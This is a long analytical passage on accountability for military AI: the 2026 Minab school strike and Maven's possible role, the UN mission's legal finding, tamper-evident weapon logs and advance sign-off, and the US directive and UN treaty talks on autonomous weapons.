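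The two explanations are compatible, because relying too much on software is a human mistake. To determine how much Maven contributed, an investigator would need to know what it did with this particular building. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's AI model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes more cautiously that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two outlets may be describing the same step.

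More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. There still seems to be no public answer, and it matters a good deal. Three versions are possible:

- Officers took the building from an old target list, and Maven only displayed it. Without Maven, they would probably have attacked the school anyway.
- Maven ranked the building as a target because of the old label, and a person approved it after a quick look. The software then repeated somebody else's error and made it look better supported, while automation bias may explain why nobody caught it.
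- Maven had newer information about the site but failed to connect it with the old record. This would be a fault in the software or in how the military had set it up.

The leaks rule out AI having invented the target, because the wrong label came from records that people had kept, but they do not distinguish well between these three versions. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's account fits the second version best, since it describes officers relying on software for work that used to take human analysts hours.

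Speed matters even if Maven made no mistakes of its own. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Suppose (the figure is invented) that one target record in 1,000 still labels a civilian building as military, and that nobody rechecks the records. A campaign against 100 targets would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a building:

`1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095`

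A campaign against 5,500 targets would include five or six wrong ones on average. The records are equally accurate in both campaigns, but the larger one kills more of the wrong people because it uses more records.

Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did supply the record. But a system that presents targets to busy officers can display the age of each record, or hold back any target without a recent image. The public does not know whether Maven had such a safeguard. If it did and officers ignored it, Palantir's defence is strong. If it did not, Palantir and the officials who approved the design share some of the blame, because old records are an obvious danger in any targeting database.

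Better software might well have prevented the strike. A program can compare thousands of old records with new satellite images far faster than analysts can, and playground markings are not especially hard to recognise. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the inquiry exposed. Palantir has started to sell its products partly on this basis, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. But a software check would help only if commanders waited for the result before they fired.

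The staff cuts are easier to document than their effect. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth had polled the military's top commanders, and all of them wanted to keep the programme intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

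Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. That is plausible for Minab, since a person mapping civilians around the naval base would have had a good chance of finding a school with its own website. But these officials supported the programme and were judging the year as a whole. A small team might also not have got to checking this building among the hundreds of targets on the first day.

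### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. The mission, chaired by Sara Hossain, published its findings on 17 September 2026 in report A/HRC/63/61. Shalev reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply.

The mission examined two US strikes from 28 February, and headlines tend to merge them. Those of Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* both put the two under one heading. The second strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd and killed at least 22 people. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, sets out the difference:

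| | Minab | Lamerd |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Tomahawk cruise missiles | Precision Strike Missile, which spreads fragments over a wide area |
| What the mission says went wrong | A reckless failure to verify the target | The choice of a weapon that would harm too many civilians |
| Legal finding | Indiscriminate attack | Disproportionate attack |

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use Minab as a precedent. The attackers expected a military advantage only because they were mistaken about the building, so any judgment of the strike depends on how they made that mistake and how well they checked the target.

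The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires to convict, and the finding concerns a state, not a named person. The mission acknowledged in paragraph 126 of its report that it had neither US answers to its questions nor a full account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

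That paragraph does not use the word "wilfully", but the mission's reasoning depends on reading that word broadly. The mission treated the attack as criminal without finding that anyone meant to kill civilians, so it must have accepted that recklessness was enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did when it convicted Stanislav Galić.

### The legal dispute

Two days after the report appeared, Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticised the report's legal argument. The article nonetheless calls the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and says that all three countries undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. In his Lawfare article, Rona also writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

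The word "indiscriminate" is a weak point in the finding. In Additional Protocol I, it mainly covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military target, or that use weapons that can't be aimed at one. The usual example is an army firing unguided rockets into a town. At Minab, officers chose one building, which they apparently believed was part of a naval base, and hit it with precise missiles. This looks more like an attack on the wrong target than an indiscriminate one.

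Amnesty had already made the mission's argument in March, when it said that US forces would have recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack if they had failed to take proper steps to check the target. On this view, an officer who has not properly checked a building is firing at coordinates rather than at a military target. This makes some sense for a target that nobody had looked at for ten years, but it would turn most careless misidentifications into indiscriminate attacks, and the term would then mean little more than "unverified".

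The mission could have reasoned more simply that, because the school was the object of the attack, the natural charge is an attack on civilians or a civilian object. The officers apparently made a mistake of fact, which would protect them from that charge unless a court accepted the broader reading of "wilfully" and found that somebody had gone ahead with the strike despite real doubts about the building.

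No treaty settles whether that reading applies here. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified Additional Protocol I or joined the International Criminal Court, so the mission has to rely on customary law. Cox, a former US Army legal adviser, considers the customary-law authorities for recklessness circular. The Rome Statute would not help much anyway, because it does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate war crime.

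Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, acknowledges that US leaders say they would never intentionally strike a school, but argues that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it. The public evidence for recklessness is mixed. The school had been visible in satellite images for years, so the failure to check looks very careless. But recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and relying on an old record can leave people unaware of it.

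Evidence about senior officials has a similar limit. If Hegseth ended the civilian-protection programme against the advice of every commander he asked, he knew that this might lead to civilian deaths. It does not follow that he knew Central Command was about to attack a particular building based on a ten-year-old label. A prosecutor would need documents or witnesses to connect the two.

Judging by what is public, the mission seems to have concluded somewhat more than its evidence supports. The Pentagon is in a weak position to complain, because it holds the documents that could prove the mission wrong and did not supply them.

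The case for an ordinary breach of the law of war is much stronger, since that does not require a guilty individual. In March, Rona stressed the distinction between a violation and a war crime, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Checking a fixed building takes a recent satellite image and a few minutes, and the United States had chosen the day the war began, so it is hard to see why a check was not feasible.

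Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also address the breach before accountability. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published on 17 November, examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of humanitarian law. US accountability for it is left to a second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published a day later. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, is more concerned with prevention, and argues that the law itself requires armed forces to learn from the strike and reform.

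### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iran fired the missile | Excluded | Tomahawk fragments, the video from the base, and Cooper's statement that the strike correlated with a US one |
| A missile aimed at the base went astray, or a blast there destroyed the school | Excluded, unless the leaks are badly wrong | Direct hits on a building for which officers had reportedly set coordinates |
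| The school was part of an active base | Excluded | The wall, and no sign of military use |
| Outdated data led officers to the wrong building | Well supported, but incomplete | It fits the pattern of hits and several independent leaks, but does not explain why nobody checked |
| AI alone caused the strike | Excluded | The wrong label came from human records, and officers drew up the coordinates |
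| Officers trusted Maven too much, and staff cuts removed a check | Open | The source is an unpublished inquiry, known through the press |
| Somebody knew that the building was a school and attacked it anyway | Very unlikely, but not excluded | No public evidence for it, and the old map explains the strike without it |
| Somebody knew that the records were unreliable and accepted the risk | Open | Only the people involved and their documents could establish what they knew |

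"Outdated data" is therefore true, but it is still an excuse if the explanation stops there. It rebuts the charge that US forces meant to kill children, which few serious critics make, but barely addresses the charge that they accepted the risk of doing so.

Airwars still listed the US position as "under investigation" on 8 October 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published its inquiry since. The target file should give the date of the last image anyone examined, the name of the officer who approved the strike and how long approval took. It may also show whether Maven put the building on the list. An outsider with those four facts could answer most of the open questions, except what the officers privately suspected.

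## Keeping records and making rules so that failure cannot serve as an excuse

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab, so outsiders cannot see who approved the target or when anyone last checked it. Anybody who examines a killing months later depends on records made beforehand, and on whether people could alter them afterwards. Armies could solve much of this problem with ordinary paperwork and some cryptography, but they would also have to show the records to somebody else.

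### What a commander should sign before switching on the gun

A machine malfunctions when it does something other than what it was supposed to do. If nobody wrote down what the hypothetical checkpoint gun was supposed to do, officials can decide what that was after the driver is dead. A commander could prevent this by filling in a sheet like the one below before each deployment (the entries are invented).

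| What to fix in advance | Entry for the checkpoint gun | What an investigator can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Vehicles that pass the marker post at more than 40 km/h after a warning light | Whether the car met the rule. If it did, the gun did not malfunction |
| Area and time | 150 metres of road, from 6 pm to 6 am on one night | Whether the gun fired outside either limit |
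| Accepted error rate | At most one wrongful engagement per 1,000 civilian cars | Whether the number of errors so far fits that rate |
| Test evidence | 3,000 civilian cars at dusk, in rain and on a slope, with no wrongful shots, using software version 4.2 | Whether the version and the conditions were the same |
| Signature | The colonel who approved the deployment | Who had seen the evidence and could have refused |

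Suppose 2,000 civilian cars pass in a month. At the accepted rate, the gun would attack about two of them. If it attacks two, the colonel cannot call either death unforeseeable, because she signed for that risk. If it attacks eight, her figure is probably wrong, because at that rate, with independent errors, the chance of eight or more attacks is about one in 900. Either the tests did not resemble the road or something has changed since, and an engineer can look for the difference.

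Officers may refuse to sign something that looks like permission to kill two innocent drivers. Lawyers could also reasonably worry that soldiers would treat the figure as an allowance. It would not be one, because each attack would still have to meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. But the risk to drivers exists whether or not anyone writes it down. An officer who refuses to sign may have noticed that the test evidence is weak, and it is better to learn this before the robot is deployed.

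The wrong person could also end up signing. If headquarters makes the sergeant on duty sign, she may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system she barely controls. The signer needs the power to refuse the deployment, and whoever ran the tests should sign for the results.

### Arkin's responsibility adviser

Ronald Arkin designed software called the responsibility adviser, described with Wagner and Duncan in 2009, that does part of this job. It works alongside the ethical governor, the program that blocks forbidden shots. Before a mission, the adviser identifies the operator and displays the rules in force. The operator must accept responsibility by name before the robot may use lethal force.

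During the mission, if the operator wants to take a shot that the governor has blocked, the adviser displays a warning that identifies the rule the shot would break. It then requires a justification for the override and records it with the name of the person who gave it.

Suppose the checkpoint gun had such a program, and the sergeant wanted to fire at a car that was slowing down. She would see a warning that the car was below the speed limit, and might type "driver about to throw something". If the driver had only raised his hand, investigators could read the reason she gave before anyone knew the outcome, and she could not say later that the gun had fired by itself.

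The adviser would do less to stop the lieutenant who lowered the speed setting to kill a man he knew. Once he had changed the setting, the rules permitted the shot, so he had nothing to override. The program would have to treat a change to the settings as an override too, by showing a warning and requiring a justification. Even then, he could make up a plausible justification, such as a suspected car bomb. Honest operators would also get used to the warnings, and after a month of false alarms they might type little more than "threat" as their justification.

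### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Such a record is of little use if the people it incriminates can edit it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who campaign for limits on military robots, considers how a state could prove that a person had decided on each attack if a treaty banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones. It proposes that states keep a record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and did. A cryptographic seal would let inspectors detect later changes, and the state could keep the contents secret until somebody had reason to ask for them.

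The seal relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint also depends on all earlier entries.

Real hash functions are too long to work by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. Add the previous fingerprint, the time written as a number and the speed in km/h. Multiply the sum by 37 and keep the last three digits. On the night of the killing, the log might look like this:

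| Entry in the gun's log | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40, speed limit 40 | (0 + 1740 + 40) × 37 = 65,860 | 860 |
| 18:52, lieutenant changes speed limit to 10 | (860 + 1852 + 10) × 37 = 100,714 | 714 |
| 19:05, gun fires at a car doing 20 | (714 + 1905 + 20) × 37 = 97,643 | 643 |

The gun sends each fingerprint to an outside body as soon as it has calculated it. The next morning, the lieutenant changes the 10 in the second entry to 40. The log now appears to show a gun that broke its own rule by firing at a slow car, which looks like a malfunction. But the second entry now gives

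`(860 + 1852 + 40) × 37 = 101,824`

so its fingerprint should be 824, while the log still has 714. If he notices this and recalculates the rest of the chain, the last fingerprint becomes 713. The file is then consistent, but the outside body received 643 at 19:05, and he cannot change its copy. Without that copy, anyone who controlled the whole file could rewrite it undetected.

The toy version is easy to cheat. If the lieutenant also changed the time from 18:52 to 18:22, the sum and every fingerprint would stay the same. Cryptographers designed functions such as SHA-256 to make this kind of substitution practically impossible.

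A hash chain reveals later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was recorded. If a wet connector makes the radar wrongly read 70 km/h, the log will preserve that error. An army could also deposit fingerprints from several invented logs and later produce whichever suited it, so the outside body should accept only one chain for each weapon.

### What the records leave out

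The state that used the weapon usually holds the log, and a digital fingerprint of the log is useless to an inspector who never receives the log itself. Israel published neither its findings on Beit Hanoun nor the data behind them. A court hearing a claim for compensation could treat a state's refusal to produce the log as evidence against the state. In a criminal trial, it would be unfair to count that refusal against the accused officer, who may have no power to release the log. If states had to pay compensation without proof of fault, as Crootof has proposed, they would save no money by hiding the log.

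Even a complete log does not reveal a motive. The log in the example shows that somebody used the lieutenant's account to lower the limit 13 minutes before the shot, but not whether he recognised the car, had received a warning about a bomb, or had lent a colleague his password. To establish his motive, investigators would still need messages, witnesses and evidence of the quarrel between the two men.

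Some secrecy is legitimate. An enemy who learns that the gun ignores cars below 40 km/h can send a car bomb at 39. Fingerprints let the state commit itself to a record without disclosing it. But short entries are easy to guess. Anyone who had the fingerprint of a speed limit could calculate the fingerprints of every limit from 1 to 200 and see which one matched. The gun should therefore add a long random number to each entry, and the state should keep that number secret until it releases the entry. Inspectors with security clearance could read recent logs, and the public could read older ones once the army has changed its settings.

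Drones that disappear behind enemy lines are a harder problem because investigators may never recover their memory. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people entered before launch still matters for liability. Before take-off, an army could deposit a digital fingerprint of the target profile, the search area and the software version. If wreckage turned up later, as it did after the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators could compare its software with the version the army claimed to have launched. They would still not know what the camera captured in the last seconds. Commanders know before launch that such a drone may leave no record, which is a reason to give it a smaller search area and less ambiguous targets.

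### Are machines easier to audit than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that machines make killing easier to investigate. A machine has no comrades to protect, whereas about half of the troops surveyed in Iraq in 2006 did not say that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. A good log is also a better source for times, speeds and settings than a frightened person's memory, as with the Aegis record from the Vincennes.

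But armies can keep such logs without giving up human control. Gubrud and Altmann wanted them for weapons that people operate, and a soldier can wear a camera. The argument also depends on armies wanting a record, but US commanders turned down data recorders for their Patriots in 1991. A learned classifier's log may show only that the software labelled a carpet as a rocket launcher with 93 per cent confidence, not why.

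Access to the evidence matters most, because an army can withhold a robot's log from the first day but will find it harder to keep a whole platoon quiet for years. A robot is therefore easier to audit than a soldier for an investigator with full access, but often harder for a bereaved family.

### The Pentagon's rules on testing and approval

The best-known national rules are the US military's DoD Directive 3000.09. The military issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must approve weapons that are not exempt before development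 and again before the military fields them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this review in urgent cases.

This policy covers much of the advance sign-off, including named officials and limits on area and time. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require the Pentagon to publish the test results. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. Just Security notes that US diplomats defended the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers every weapon from ship guns to drones, but a commander still needs to know how much human judgment each mission requires.

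In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the policy is unclear on whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If it does and an attack is unlawful, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A signed sheet could settle this beforehand, for example by stating that the approval ends once the formation breaks up.

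The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, and separately called for standard methods of testing AI for national security. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition omits the number of tests behind a claim of reliability, so a weapon that had passed ten tests and one that had passed 10,000 could both meet it.

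Another of its requirements bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House intended this to stop companies from interfering with the military's systems, but it could also help investigators. If the Pentagon keeps a record of each approved change, an engineer should be able to establish which version was running on the day of a killing.

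President Trump signed the memorandum in June 2026. The revised directive had not come out by late September, and there has been no sign of it since. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog, which found that, according to officials, some of the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its guidelines. A stricter directive would not help much if developers could follow it just as loosely.

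### What negotiators cut from the UN text

In July 2026, the UN expert group's draft covered both testing and record-keeping, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, with four measures to put this into practice, and for tests in realistic and varied surroundings. Weapons had to be predictable and reliable. They also had to be traceable and explainable, meaning that people could reconstruct how a weapon had reached its decision.

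Earlier versions dealt with software updates and blame. The group's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. The March draft recognised that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed that sentence in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

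*US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an IANS article citing The Washington Post, says that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day of the September session. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also dropped explainability, traceability, and references to the design and development of weapons. The report still describes human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with the law.

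Those cuts removed the parts most useful to somebody checking a claim of malfunction. If weapons need not be reliable or traceable, nobody has to measure their error rate or keep a log. Washington would find it awkward to defend the deletion of "reliable" by arguing that the word settles little without a number, which no state had proposed, because the White House's own memorandum from June requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The US government may accept the standard but not want other countries to judge whether it has met it. The government did not answer the newspaper's questions.

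Turkey accepted the text, but its delegate said in the United Nations transcript that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

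Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds two other gaps in the final report. The report covers human control before and during deployment but does little about drones that nobody can observe, and it gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. The second gap also affects testing, because the company often holds the test results that a commander would need to see before signing.

### The November 2026 conference

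The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what to do with the report. All 128 member states had to agree on any decision.

Support for a treaty was broad. Mexico, Brazil, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand pressed states to negotiate a binding agreement within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a slower timetable, with a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST makes clear that the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

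The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and it raised procedural objections from the first day, when it blocked the agenda. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, describes how the wording changed during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended shortly before five.

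The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and his government called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni's description seems generous, since the United States or Russia can still veto a binding text in 2028. But the group at least has a task and a deadline, and it could restore traceability if those two governments changed their minds.

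Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and both would probably stay out of a new one. Its members could still require sealed logs and advance sign-off from one another's forces, and learn something about whether the system works.

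On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog returned to the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which the expert group had left out. The ICRC had explained in the August working paper that it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Its proposed rule covers any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the 1997 mine treaty.

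The ICRC wants to restrict weapons aimed at objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but not when it carries only civilians in the afternoon, and a drone that cannot tell the difference may attack it anyway. The expert group's drafts included this restriction until at least December 2025.

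Both rules would make a false claim of malfunction harder to sustain, because investigators could find a breach in the target profile itself. If they recovered a module containing code for attacking people or buses, they could establish that the state had broken the rule without knowing what the camera saw or what anyone intended.
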